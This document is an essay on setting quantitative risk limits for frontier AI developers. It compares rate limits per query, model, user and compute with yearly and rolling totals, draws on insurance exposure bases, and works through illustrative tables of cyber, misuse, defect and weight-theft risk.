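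Evidence from frontier models is more dramatic but harder to interpret. Pretraining, the first stage of training, teaches a model to predict text, and pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, gives the company's record of this loss, and *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses it for METR. The data cover 13 models, all scored on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

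That graph plots loss against release date, so it can't separate better methods from larger training runs. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a LessWrong post, argues that the most likely explanation for the jump is that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research and unused compute within a few months. Even on this account, part of the jump came from research that made each operation more productive. A regulator who had used the 2022 to 2025 models to estimate capability from compute would probably have underestimated the 2026 models.

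The jump might also be partly an artefact of measurement. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) relays this concern from the philosopher Toby Ord. The blog's author doubts it but notes that OpenAI admits the sample of code is small.

Pachocki wants developers to use loss as a shared measure for safety standards. Under the proposal, as described in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), companies would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and none would cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Loss has an advantage over compute because it reflects gains in pretraining efficiency that a count of operations does not capture.

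Pretraining loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model attempts tasks and training rewards its successes. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3. Their pretraining losses were about the same, yet they scored 127 and 149 for capability, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. A threshold on total training compute would include the operations used in that stage, but it would count them the same as pretraining operations, even though the capability gained per FLOP can differ greatly between the two stages.

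A cap on loss would slow progress without stopping it. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates that among open-weight reasoning models, capability at a given loss rises about half as fast as it does at the frontier of such models, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. Ivanov is unsure whether this holds for the leading companies' closed models, especially if a cap pushed them to focus entirely on the later stages of training. Lorica reports that Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, shares that worry about incentives and adds that companies could use the waiting time to find better ways to train.

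## Limits per calendar year

A yearly limit caps the total probability that a developer causes a given harm within one year. It counts every source of risk, including public products, internal use, tests that go wrong and stolen weights. A developer therefore gains no extra allowance by splitting a model into versions, counting queries differently or moving work in-house. The allowance also stays the same when use grows, as in SESAR's target that the yearly number of fatal accidents should not rise with air traffic. A yearly limit most closely matches the risk the public bears, which is the combined risk from everything the developer does.

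However, some figures stated per year are rates per unit of activity, not totals for a calendar year. Campos and colleagues convert aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours into one per 114,155 plane-years, where a plane-year is one aircraft flying continuously for a year. If 10,000 aircraft were always in the air (an illustrative number), failures at that rate would happen about once every 11 years. The number of plane-years or reactor-years in each calendar year grows with activity.

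Yearly allowances also add up over time. If the years are independent, the 10% yearly chance of an attack in Campos and colleagues' critical infrastructure example would become about a 65% chance of at least one attack within ten years. A limit of 10^-4 a year would allow about a 1% chance over a century.

### Yearly damage from cyberattacks

The most developed yearly estimates for AI concern cybercrime. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe SaferAI's method for reaching claims such as an X% chance of more than $Y of cyber damage in a year. For each type of attack, they multiply four factors:

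expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success

Suppose 1,000 criminal groups each make 20 attempts a year, 5% succeed, and a success costs the victim $200,000. The expected damage is $200 million a year. If AI doubles the number of attempts and raises the success rate to 7.5%, the damage is $600 million, and AI accounts for $400 million of it. (These numbers are illustrative.)

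In this method, analysts first choose attack scenarios, model each one, and estimate the damage without AI. Experts then judge how each factor would change if an AI system could solve benchmark tasks of a given difficulty. They give ranges as well as best guesses, and a computer samples from those ranges many times to produce a distribution of yearly damage. A limit on catastrophes requires the whole distribution, because an expected loss of $1 billion a year could mean losing $1 billion every year or a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of losing $1 trillion.

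Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied the method to nine types of attack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. For seven of them, they estimated higher yearly damage when attackers had the best AI of late 2025. They advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, and AI models have improved a great deal since then.

Their panel of nine cybersecurity specialists estimated the factors for ransomware attacks on smaller businesses and disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities of success. Language models acting as experts gave probabilities within 6% of the humans' estimates on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. Turning a risk per attempt into a risk per year requires the number of attackers and attempts, so a yearly figure depends heavily on the factors that experts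 know least about.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar formula to compare companies' safety frameworks. It estimates that public access to a model as good at hacking as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released in April 2026, would add about $67.9 billion a year to the damage from cybercrime. To stay below the paper's reference line of $1 billion a year, the developer would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what public access would give them.

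The $1 billion figure comes from a California law, SB 53, which applies it to a single incident. Anterola and colleagues attribute about 73% of their total to phishing, email fraud and common malware, where each attack does little damage. A million thefts of $1,000 would use up a yearly limit of $1 billion, but none of them would count under a limit per incident. The July text of the FRONTIER Act also counted only single incidents, so it would not have counted these thefts either.

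The $67.9 billion is a rough illustration. It scales with an estimate that cybercrime costs $500 billion a year, which could be as low as $100 billion or as high as $1 trillion. Anterola and colleagues chose many of the other inputs themselves, and they leave out the help that AI gives to defenders. Even if defenders cancelled out all the added phishing, fraud and common malware, about $18 billion would remain. The $67.9 billion could also be too low, because it treats the added attacks as a fraction of today's number. If AI agents launch attacks on their own, the number of attacks may depend on what the agents can do rather than on the number of criminals.

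These models estimate risk but do not set limits on it. To compare the results with its own limit, a company would first need to state that limit in numbers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company's framework 0% on this point because it referred only to "severe harm" without defining the term.

### Russell's ceiling on extinction risk

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard textbook on AI, has suggested a yearly ceiling on the risk of human extinction. In pre-trial testimony on 2 December 2025 in Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI, he put the risk that humanity would accept at "closer to 1 in 100 million per year", comparing it with natural dangers such as asteroids. PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI* quotes the testimony.

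In an interview that month, Whitworth (2025), *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks*, Russell derives the limit differently. He starts with one in ten million per year as the acceptable chance of a nuclear meltdown. He reasons that extinction would be far worse, so its acceptable chance must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion.

The asteroid comparison is a better argument than the meltdown comparison. The NRC's goal for core damage is 10^-4 per reactor-year, a thousand times looser than the meltdown figure in the interview. Koch's *Germansplaining* reports a talk in which Russell used one in a million. Applying the same steps to the NRC's goal would give an extinction ceiling of 10^-5 to 10^-6. It is also unclear why extinction should be only 10 to 100 times less acceptable than a meltdown.

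Russell compares the ceiling with the risks that leading AI executives have acknowledged, and the size of the gap depends on the unit of time. In the interview, he says AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous. In Koch's account of the talk, the factor is 10 million. The larger factor comes from dividing one in ten by one in 100 million, which treats both as covering the same period, although executives usually give their estimates without one. Spreading a 10% risk over a century makes it about 0.1% a year, which would give a factor within the interview's range.

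A forecast with a stated period avoids this problem. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI causes human extinction within the next decade at more than 10%. That is over 1% a year, about a million times Russell's ceiling. Hubinger's figure is a personal judgment, and Russell testified that nobody can put a reliable percentage on the risk, partly because researchers do not understand how these systems work. Even if Hubinger's figure were a thousand times too high, the risk would still be about a thousand times the ceiling.

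Russell wants developers to prove before deployment that the risk of losing control is low enough. No test could show that the risk is as low as 10^-8 a year, so in practice that ceiling would block any system that might plausibly cause extinction until someone had a convincing theoretical argument for its safety. That would fit Russell's view that making AI more capable is not sensible at present. Someone who thinks the benefits justify more risk would have to argue for a higher ceiling.

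Some of the danger may also come from a single event, such as the first release of a system far more capable than people. *AI Reference Classes* (Freitas Groff, 2023) separates risks that make sense per year from risks that belong to a one-time event. A yearly limit should count the whole risk of such a release in the year it happens. If the release carried a one-in-a-million chance of extinction, that year's risk would be 100 times Russell's ceiling. Spreading the same risk over a century would give one in 100 million per year, which would appear to meet the ceiling.

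### Turning the yearly total into a rate

Engineers can't design a product to a yearly total alone, because the total depends on how much people use the product. A developer would therefore forecast the year's use, divide the yearly limit by the forecast, enforce the resulting rate, and recalculate it as actual use becomes known.

Suppose the larger illustrative developer has an allowance of 10^-4 and forecasts 3 × 10^12 queries. The limit per query is then 3.3 × 10^-17. If use reaches 10^13 queries and nobody changes that limit, a model exactly at the limit has a risk of 3.3 × 10^-4 for the year, more than three times the allowance.

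In the table below, queries grow from 10^12 in the first quarter to 4 × 10^12 in the last, again reaching 10^13 for the year. At the end of each quarter, the developer subtracts the risk incurred so far from the allowance. It then divides the remainder by a new forecast of queries, which assumes that each remaining quarter will have as many queries as the one just ended. Each quarter's risk is exactly at the limit in force at the time.

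| Quarter (all figures illustrative) | Queries | Limit per query | Risk in the quarter | Allowance left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^12 | 3.3 × 10^-17 | 3.3 × 10^-5 | 6.7 × 10^-5 |
| 2 | 2 × 10^12 | 2.2 × 10^-17 | 4.4 × 10^-5 | 2.2 × 10^-5 |
| 3 | 3 × 10^12 | 5.6 × 10^-18 | 1.7 × 10^-5 | 5.6 × 10^-6 |
| 4 | 4 × 10^12 | 1.9 × 10^-18 | 7.4 × 10^-6 | −1.9 × 10^-6 |

Recalculating keeps the year's risk to about 1.02 × 10^-4, only 2% over the allowance, but queries in the last quarter have to be 18 times safer than those in the first. With a correct forecast in January, the limit would have been 10^-17 all year, which is easier to plan for. A developer that could not make its model safer than 3.3 × 10^-17 per query would use up its allowance by the end of June and have to close the service for the rest of the year.

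Before that point, the developer could restrict its riskiest uses, which may account for most of the danger and little of the traffic. Campos and colleagues propose something similar for capabilities. They would set a minimum safeguard performance for each level of measured capability and pause development if the safeguards fell short. Under a yearly total, the required safeguards would also depend on use. If use tripled and the model stayed the same, the safeguards would have to cut the share of dangerous answers they let through to a third.

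Risk from earlier quarters must still count against the yearly limit, even if no harm occurred. If the regulator restored the full allowance after every safe quarter, the developer could take on four times the yearly limit. All these entries are estimates, since nobody can observe a risk of 3.3 × 10^-5 in a quarter.

The developer can skip most of this for a shared defect if it shows that the defect's probability is below 10^-4, because that caps the yearly risk no matter how much the system is used.

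### How far forecasts of use can miss

Traffic on Google's direct service for customers more than quadrupled in a year, according to Rijo's figures, which gives an idea of how wrong a forecast could be. If growth was steady, a forecast of no growth would have been too low by a factor of 2.3 over the year. A forecast of 54% growth, the rate at which the number of people using Google's chatbot app grew, would still have been too low by a factor of 1.9. If the risk per token stayed the same, the yearly risk would have exceeded the limit by the same factors.

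Using the previous year's total as the forecast would be worse, because if traffic kept growing at that pace, the actual total would be 4.6 times the forecast. Even recalculating every quarter would catch a sudden jump, like the tripling of queries to Google's app, only after three months of much heavier use.

Developers also have a reason to forecast too few queries, since a lower forecast gives them a looser limit per query. A regulator could require them to use the forecast they give investors, which they have a reason to keep high. The regulator could also deduct any excess from the next year's allowance, but the public would already have faced the extra risk.

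It is safer to plan for more use than expected. If the illustrative developer had divided its yearly limit by 10^13 queries from the start and received only 3 × 10^12, its yearly risk would have been 3 × 10^-5. Each query would have been about three times safer than necessary, which may mean refusing some legitimate requests. For catastrophic harm, that seems a reasonable tradeoff to avoid a late correction like the one in the table.

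### January to December, or any twelve months

A calendar year has an arbitrary boundary. Suppose the developer launches a new agent in December and runs a risk of 9 × 10^-5 that month and the same in January. If the risk from the other months of each year adds up to 10^-5, both years comply with the limit of 10^-4. Yet within two months the public faces a risk of 1.8 × 10^-4, nearly twice what the limit seems to allow in a whole year.

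A rolling limit covers every period of twelve consecutive months, so it would count December and January together. After the launch in December, the developer would have almost no allowance left until the following December. The only drawback is some inconvenience, because the developer has to estimate its risk every month and can't reset its total at the start of its financial year. Neither a calendar-year limit nor a rolling one prevents the developer from using its whole allowance in a week. That would require an additional limit over a shorter period.

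Rolling windows also help when several generations of models pass within a year. In Anterola and colleagues' figures, no model released by February 2026 had completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Two models released that April completed it, GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10 attempts and Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. A risk assessment made in January would have been badly out of date by spring. A yearly limit therefore needs a new risk estimate for each model, weighted by the fraction of the year the model is in service.

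Even with good estimates, a calendar-year limit lets a developer save up its allowance for a more dangerous model. Suppose the limit is 10^-4 a year and the developer's models pose a risk equivalent to 3 × 10^-5 a year from January to August. They use 2 × 10^-5 of the allowance, and the remaining 8 × 10^-5 would cover four months of a model whose risk is 2.4 × 10^-4 a year. The developer could launch that model in September and still meet the limit for the year. It could then keep the model running until the end of May, when the next year's allowance would run out. Under a rolling limit, it would have to reduce the risk or withdraw the model in January.

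### Large and small developers

A developer with 3 × 10^9 queries a year and an allowance of 10^-4 may run a risk of 3.3 × 10^-14 per query, a thousand times more than one with 3 × 10^12 queries and the same allowance. The public faces the same yearly risk from each, although the difference per query looks unfair to the larger company. A small company's risk of causing a catastrophe is not acceptable just because few people use its product.

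The greater difficulty is that the total risk grows with the number of developers. A hundred companies with an allowance of 10^-4 each could together pose a risk of nearly 1% a year, and a large company could gain allowances by splitting up. For a country, a limit per developer is another rate limit, much like a limit per reactor. To keep the total fixed, the regulator would have to set one allowance for the whole industry and divide it among developers.

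Dividing the allowance in proportion to use would give every company the same limit per query. With an industry total of 10^-4, the smaller company in the example would receive about 10^-7 a year. That might be fair for risks that grow with use, but the probability of a dangerous defect does not shrink because a model has fewer customers. If that probability were 10^-5, the small company would exceed its limit by a factor of 100, while a large company with an equally sound model would pass easily. Equal shares would avoid this problem, but they would shrink every time a new company entered the market.

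### Harm that arrives later

Some of the risk a developer creates this year is a risk of harm only in later years, as when someone uses a model's advice to start building a biological weapon. If the limit counts harm in the year it occurs, the developer may use up a later year's allowance before that year begins. The developer could also have left the business by then, in which case the limit would no longer restrain it.

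The better rule is to count the risk in the year of the use that creates it, even if the harm comes much later. The developer is then accountable for the risk while it can still refuse a request or withdraw a product. However, the estimate is less certain, because assessors must judge what people will do with the model's help over several years. Regulators also can't check a year's figure soon after the year ends, and twelve months without an attack provide little evidence about whether the estimate was right.

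This rule is strictest for published weights, which the developer can't recall. If people use a released model for five years, at a risk of 3 × 10^-5 a year, the release stays within an annual limit of 10^-4 when risk is counted year by year. But the decision to publish creates all five years of risk at once, about 1.5 × 10^-4, so under this rule the release would break the limit.

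## Choosing and combining units

When insurers design a policy, they choose a unit of exposure, which they call an exposure base, and multiply the number of units by a rate to get the premium. Car insurers usually count each car for each month or year of cover, and insurers of workplace injuries use the employer's payroll. Insurers' tests for a good exposure base help in choosing among rate limits on AI but are less suited to judging a total limit.

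### Four tests from insurance

According to Werner and Modlin's *Ratemaking*, a textbook from the US-based Casualty Actuarial Society, an exposure base should be proportional to expected loss, practical to measure and verify, and consistent with what the industry already uses.

A base is proportional if doubling the number of units doubles the expected loss, other things being equal. Insuring a house for two years leads to about twice the expected claims of insuring it for one, but a $200,000 house doesn't necessarily have twice the expected claims of a $100,000 house. Insurers can therefore count house-years and use the amount of cover to adjust the rate. Even a good base only approximates the real exposure. Bouska (1989), in *Exposure Bases Revisited*, points out that a car with a drunk driver is far more likely to be in a collision than a car in a locked garage, yet a month of insuring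 either counts as the same exposure.

Insurers often have to compromise on the exposure base because the ideal one is hard to measure. For a manufacturer's liability, the ideal base would be the number of its products in use, but few companies can track that, so insurers count sales. Sales approximate use well for cups of coffee but poorly for lawnmowers, which stay in use for years. According to the ratemaking chapter of the Casualty Actuarial Society's *Foundations of Casualty Actuarial Science* (2001), an older textbook, even the most reasonable base is useless if nobody can determine it accurately.

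Past practice matters because changing the exposure base makes premiums jump for some customers and leaves the old loss data in the old unit. In the 1980s, some American employers complained that payroll overstated their risk, since paying higher wages does not make an injured worker's medical treatment cost more. Data from Oregon partly supported them. Among medium-sized employers, unionised ones had 12% lower losses per dollar of premium, but small employers showed no such bias. Insurers kept payroll and adjusted other parts of their pricing. AI has little established practice, so a regulator can still choose a unit with little disruption.

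Werner and Modlin treat resistance to manipulation as part of practicality. A driver asked to estimate next year's mileage may lie, but would find it harder to hide a car. Bouska makes resistance to manipulation a separate test and extends it to the insurer's own staff, who may enter a low exposure figure to win a customer in a competitive market. An audit should correct the figure, but usually only eighteen months later. An AI evaluator who depends on developers for work would have a similar reason to accept a count that suits them.

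Applying the four tests to the six units gives these results:

| Unit | Does expected harm rise in proportion? | Can outsiders check the count? | Past practice | Easiest manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | For defects, yes; for misuse and everyday errors, no | Yes, if the rule defines a new model | Common for approvals and company frameworks | Present a new model as an update, or one model as several |
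| Deployment | Only if deployments have similar users, tools and volume | Partly; other companies' products are hard to see | Safety cases | Split or merge services |
| Query or agent run | For independent errors, yes | Yes, with access to the developer's logs | Common in testing | Break a run into more steps |
| User | For misuse, only if the count covers malicious users | Accounts yes, people no | Little for catastrophic harm | Count dormant or duplicate accounts |
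| Compute | Loosely, and less so as efficiency changes | Fairly well, at data centres | Triggers for extra duties | Use a needlessly large model |
| Calendar year | No; the count stays at one as use grows | Yes, trivially | Most numerical proposals for AI | Split the company, or time launches around the year's end |

The calendar year fails the test of proportionality completely. This makes it unsuitable for setting insurance premiums, because an insurer wants its income to grow with its expected claims. It can still work for a total limit, which is meant to stop risk from growing with activity. Proportionality remains the right test for any rate that a regulator derives from that limit.

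Insurers working out how to cover AI agents need both kinds of figure. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) calculate expected loss as severity times probability times usage. They consider a customer's revenue a crude measure of usage, since one firm may occasionally summarise documents while another of the same size runs fleets of customer-service agents. They would prefer to count requests or tokens, which a model provider could report automatically, much as a device in a car reports mileage. They also warn that over 80% of deployments depend on three model providers, so a single defect could produce claims from many customers at once. Because usage alone doesn't capture that danger, they want premiums to include a separate charge for it.

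### Matching units to hazards

**Independent errors** increase with the number of queries or agent runs. For example, an agent that controls industrial equipment has another chance to make a dangerous mistake each time it runs. Some runs put far more at stake than others, so a regulator could weight them differently. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) compares flat and usage-based insurance premiums for agents with premiums calculated from traces, which are records of an agent's actions. Software sorts the actions into classes such as reading, deleting and making payments. A session's risk score combines the average risk of its actions with the risk of the worst ones, so one dangerous action can dominate the score. Under this weighting, a run that deletes a database would count for more than a long run that only reads files.

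**Deliberate misuse** grows with the number of malicious users and how much each can do. In one calculation by Murray and colleagues, 10 criminal groups each make 200 ransomware attacks a year, 6.4% of the attacks succeed, and each success does $0.8 million of damage, for a total of about $102 million a year. One more group would add about $10 million, but more honest customers would not change the total.

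The number of malicious users who can get real help also depends on how a developer releases its model. Anterola and colleagues account for this with a multiplier, which is 1 for public access through the developer's own service, less than 1 for restricted access, and possibly more than 1 for published weights, because anyone can copy those and remove the safeguards. They consider the evidence for these values the weakest part of their model.

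For **a shared defect**, the unit should be the distinct model, because the yearly risk levels off at the probability that the defect exists. Fine-tuned copies and monthly updates should mostly count with the original, because they probably inherit its defects. Deployments still matter somewhat because, as Trout and colleagues note, two products built on the same model can fail in very different ways if their safeguards and instructions differ. A defect may therefore be harmless in a homework helper but dangerous in an agent with access to a bank's computers.

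**Theft of weights** depends on how long the weights are kept and at how many sites. Every extra data centre with a copy is another target. A retired model receives no queries, but its weights remain worth stealing until the developer deletes them. Bouska describes a similar case, a manufacturer that has gone out of business. An insurer counting its sales would see no exposure, but its products are still injuring people. The natural unit is one site holding the weights for one year. Sites are not fully independent, since one corrupt employee or one flaw in shared software could expose several.

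Compute doesn't match any of these hazards well, though it can serve as a rough check on a developer's count of queries.

Adding the four hazards gives an upper bound on yearly risk. The table does this for the illustrative developer, assuming that the share of malicious users stays at one in a million and that safety per unit does not change.

| Hazard (all figures illustrative) | Unit | Count, year one | Risk per unit | Risk, year one | Count, year two | Risk, year two |
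|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | Query | 10^12 | 10^-17 | 1.0 × 10^-5 | 10^13 | 1.0 × 10^-4 |
| Deliberate misuse | Malicious user per year | 500 | 8 × 10^-8 | 4.0 × 10^-5 | 1,000 | 8.0 × 10^-5 |
| Shared defects | Distinct model per year | 4 | 7.5 × 10^-6 | 3.0 × 10^-5 | 6 | 4.5 × 10^-5 |
| Theft of weights | Site per year | 5 | 4 × 10^-6 | 2.0 × 10^-5 | 8 | 3.2 × 10^-5 |
| Total | | | | 1.0 × 10^-4 | | 2.6 × 10^-4 |

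Queries grow tenfold, but the total risk grows only by a factor of 2.6. A single per-query limit covering all four hazards would have let the total risk grow tenfold, to 10^-3. Independent errors rise from 10% of the risk in year one to almost 40% in year two, so a developer that kept working mainly on misuse would neglect the fastest-growing part.

Insurers' experience of using several units at once is mixed. Werner and Modlin note that a package policy for a business may use a different base for each type of cover. During the dispute over payroll, a labour and management council in Florida proposed counting payroll for lost wages and hours worked for medical costs, but payroll was chosen instead. Until 1986, an underwriter needed six separate numbers, including payroll, receipts and the cost of contracts, to price a liability policy for a small building contractor. The insurance industry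 then simplified these policies so that payroll was enough. Each additional unit is one more number to define, audit and argue about, so a regulator should add one only where it changes the answer substantially.

### Whether permitted risk should grow with use

People who disagree about whether to limit the rate or the total often disagree about benefits. If an AI system does good each time someone uses it, a fixed total limit seems to punish the developer for serving more people. Koessler and colleagues accept that greater benefits can justify a looser limit. They describe how maritime regulators calculated the benefit to society that must accompany the risk of one death, using aviation as the model and company revenue as the measure of benefit. A limit based on this ratio would allow more total risk as use grew, as a limit per unit of energy would for power plants.

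An invented example shows how strong this argument can be. Suppose a developer's models prevent 10 deaths per billion queries, mostly through better medical advice, and save 10,000 lives in year one and 100,000 in year two. Suppose the catastrophe covered by the limit would kill a million people, and its annual probability rises with use from 10^-4 to 10^-3. Expected deaths from the catastrophe would then rise from 100 to 1,000 a year. Refusing the extra queries would prevent 900 expected deaths, but the models would save 90,000 fewer lives.

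But if the catastrophe would kill a billion people, the same increase in probability adds 900,000 deaths on average, ten times the number of lives saved. The argument from benefits therefore depends heavily on the severity of the harm. It also assumes that the ten-trillionth query is as useful as the first, although people may well use AI for the most valuable tasks first. Koessler and colleagues point out that revenue would be a poor measure of AI's benefits because it may leave out much of the value of scientific advances.

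The case for a total limit starts with the people who could not refuse the risk. Airline passengers accept some risk in return for the journey, but a pandemic or long power cut caused by AI would also kill people who have never used an AI system and may have benefited little from one. Benefits to additional customers don't compensate them. Some regulators already refuse to trade large accidents against benefits in simple proportion. The Dutch nuclear limit that Koessler and colleagues cite lowers the permitted annual probability of an accident a hundredfold for each tenfold rise in deaths, from 10^-5 for 10 deaths to 10^-7 for 100 and 10^-9 for 1,000.

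Small risks that each look acceptable can also add up unnoticed. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) warn in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that many developers judge a new model by how much risk it adds to a baseline, which may be the company's previous model or a competitor's. Every comparison can then look acceptable while the risk keeps rising, as with a series of small updates to one model, whereas measuring against a fixed total would reveal the increase.

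A rate limit seems right for harms that fall mainly on users and are small enough to compensate, such as bad financial advice. For catastrophes, the case for a limit on the total is stronger. A regulator could still raise that limit after weighing evidence of large benefits, but it would have to do so openly, whereas a rate limit lets the total rise automatically. If the regulator took two years to revise the limit, though, people might go without a useful service in the meantime.

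Developers also have commercial reasons to prefer one unit to another. Judging by incentives alone, and leaving aside anything companies have actually said:

- A limit per model would suit a developer that serves a huge public with a few general models. It would be harder on one with many specialised models.
- A limit per deployment would suit a developer that sells everything through one large service.
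- A limit per query would suit a popular chatbot, because requests for recipes dilute its average risk. A small company selling a biology model to experts would look dangerous even if its yearly risk were lower.
- A limit per user would suit services with many occasional users, and would be harder on one whose few business customers run software all day.
- A limit per unit of compute would suit developers whose models use a great deal of it for each answer, and penalise efficient ones.
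- A yearly limit of the same size for every company would suit newcomers. Large companies would gain if the regulator instead divided one total for the industry according to past use.

### A combined rule for the illustrative developer

Insurance policies commonly combine a limit on each event with a limit on the year's total. In an example from Werner and Modlin, a nurse's liability policy pays up to $100,000 for any one claim and up to $300,000 for all claims in a year. Four claims of $100,000 in a year would each be within the per-claim limit, but the insurer would pay only $300,000. The same structure works for AI, although these limits apply to payments rather than risk.

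A combined rule for the illustrative developer could have three parts:

- Its total risk from all sources over any twelve months may not exceed 10^-4.
- No model may account for more than 2.5 × 10^-5 of that risk.
- Independent errors must stay within a rate per query, which the regulator recalculates as use grows.

In year one, four models at the ceiling use up the yearly total. The next table shows three versions of year two, each with six models that share the risk equally.

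| Year two (all figures illustrative) | Safety per unit unchanged | Every model at its ceiling | Total at its limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 1.0 × 10^-4 | 3.3 × 10^-5 | 1.0 × 10^-5 |
| Deliberate misuse | 8.0 × 10^-5 | 4.0 × 10^-5 | 1.3 × 10^-5 |
| Shared defects | 4.5 × 10^-5 | 4.5 × 10^-5 | 4.5 × 10^-5 |
| Theft of weights | 3.2 × 10^-5 | 3.2 × 10^-5 | 3.2 × 10^-5 |
| Total | 2.6 × 10^-4 | 1.5 × 10^-4 | 1.0 × 10^-4 |
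| Risk per model | 4.3 × 10^-5 | 2.5 × 10^-5 | 1.7 × 10^-5 |
| Rate of independent errors per query | 10^-17 | 3.3 × 10^-18 | 10^-18 |

If the developer changes nothing, it exceeds both the ceiling and the yearly total. If it improves its safeguards until each model is at 2.5 × 10^-5, all six models meet the ceiling, but their combined risk is 1.5 × 10^-4, which is 50% more than the yearly total allows. The total is then the binding limit, and the developer has to cut its remaining risk by a third.

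In the last column it does this by reducing errors and misuse. The limit per query is then 10^-18, a tenth of the rate in year one. Dividing the entire yearly total by 10^13 queries would have given 10^-17 but left no allowance for defects, misuse or theft.

Retiring two of the six models would remove only their share of the defect risk, about 1.5 × 10^-5, if their users, including the malicious ones, took their queries to the other four. The remaining risk of 1.35 × 10^-4 would put each of the four models at 3.4 × 10^-5, above its ceiling.

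The ceiling per model limits the damage from a bad estimate, even when there is also a limit on the total. If one model used the whole allowance of 10^-4 and its assessors had underestimated its risk by a factor of ten, the true risk would be 10^-3. If four models shared the allowance equally and one of the four estimates was too low by the same factor, the true total would be 3.25 × 10^-4. The ceiling also gives a regulator something to check before each release.

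Adding up the models' risks overstates the total if the models share defects. With complete overlap, the six models' risk from defects would be 7.5 × 10^-6 instead of 4.5 × 10^-5, and the developer could use the difference elsewhere. But the developer should have to demonstrate the overlap, because the sum is the safe assumption.

Campos and colleagues describe risk tolerance as a budget that a developer can divide among capabilities. A company that concentrates on coding, for example, might give the largest share to cyberattacks. *CENTRY* (2026) divides a system's budget among its datasets, hardware and models, and proposes continuously tracking how much each has used. Dividing by component helps engineers find what to fix, but dividing by hazard is more useful when usage is growing, because each share has its own unit and the developer can forecast which will run out first.

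### Who would measure each part

The regulator would set the yearly total, keep a register of models and add up their risks. Campos and colleagues argue that a regulator should in principle set society's tolerance for risk, through a democratically legitimate process. The regulator would also have to define the harm precisely. OpenAI's framework counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gives this definition only partial credit, partly because it does not specify how many thousands.

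Developers would count queries and agent runs from their logs, and data-centre owners could roughly check those counts against the compute used. Independent evaluators would estimate the risk of a dangerous defect in each model before release. Security auditors would count the sites that hold the weights and test each site's defences.

Malicious users are the hardest to count, because they hide. An estimate would have to combine the developer's records of suspended accounts with what intelligence agencies know about criminal and terrorist groups. For business customers, model providers and cloud companies have much of the relevant information. Trout and colleagues want insurers to receive such data, including which model version a customer uses, which tools its agents call and how often the provider's safeguards block its requests. If insurers had this data, a regulator could compare a developer's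 reports with the judgment of insurers, who lose money when they underestimate risk.

### Enforcing a limit on an uncertain number

A regulator can hardly fine a company for a risk of 1.5 × 10^-4 if the true figure might be 10^-6 or 10^-2. Uncertainty that wide is realistic. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged 24 kinds of AI risk and put the probability of a catastrophic outcome above 5% for every one, even if companies and governments took cost-effective precautions. Over five years, 5% is about 1% a year, a hundred times the illustrative developer's total. The experts were judging AI as a whole, not one company, and the study acknowledges that biases may have inflated their answers. Still, if careful people can be wrong by a factor of a hundred, an estimate just above the limit is poor grounds for closing a service.

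Bouska suggests that insurers were reluctant to cover company directors against lawsuits because nobody had found a meaningful exposure base. An insurer can decline the business, but if a regulator declines to set a limit and does nothing else, developers go ahead and the public carries the risk anyway.

A combined rule can also help when the risk estimates are wrong. The counts of queries, models and sites are much more certain than the estimates of risk per unit. Suppose every risk in the illustrative developer's accounts is really ten times higher than estimated. Without the rule, its true total risk would rise from 10^-3 in year one to 2.6 × 10^-3 in year two. With the rule, it would stay at 10^-3, which is ten times what the regulator intended but does not increase with use. This works only if the estimates are wrong by the same factor each year, which is less likely when new models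 differ greatly from old ones.

Assessors can sometimes test an estimate against other facts. Murray and colleagues checked their ransomware figures by calculating what the criminals would earn. A group of ten people making 200 attacks a year, with a 6.4% success rate and an average ransom of $165,000, would take in about $2.1 million, or $210,000 each before costs. They found that plausible. An estimate ten times higher would have implied $2.1 million per person, a reason to doubt it. Assessors have few checks of this kind for catastrophes that have never happened.

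For day-to-day enforcement, a regulator could use capability thresholds derived from the limit. In a fictional example, Campos and colleagues require stronger security once a model scores 60% on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, to keep the chance of more than $500 million in damage below 1% a year. An inspector can verify the score and the security. The probability estimate is needed only to choose the threshold and the level of security, though a mistake in it would make the whole requirement too lax or too strict.

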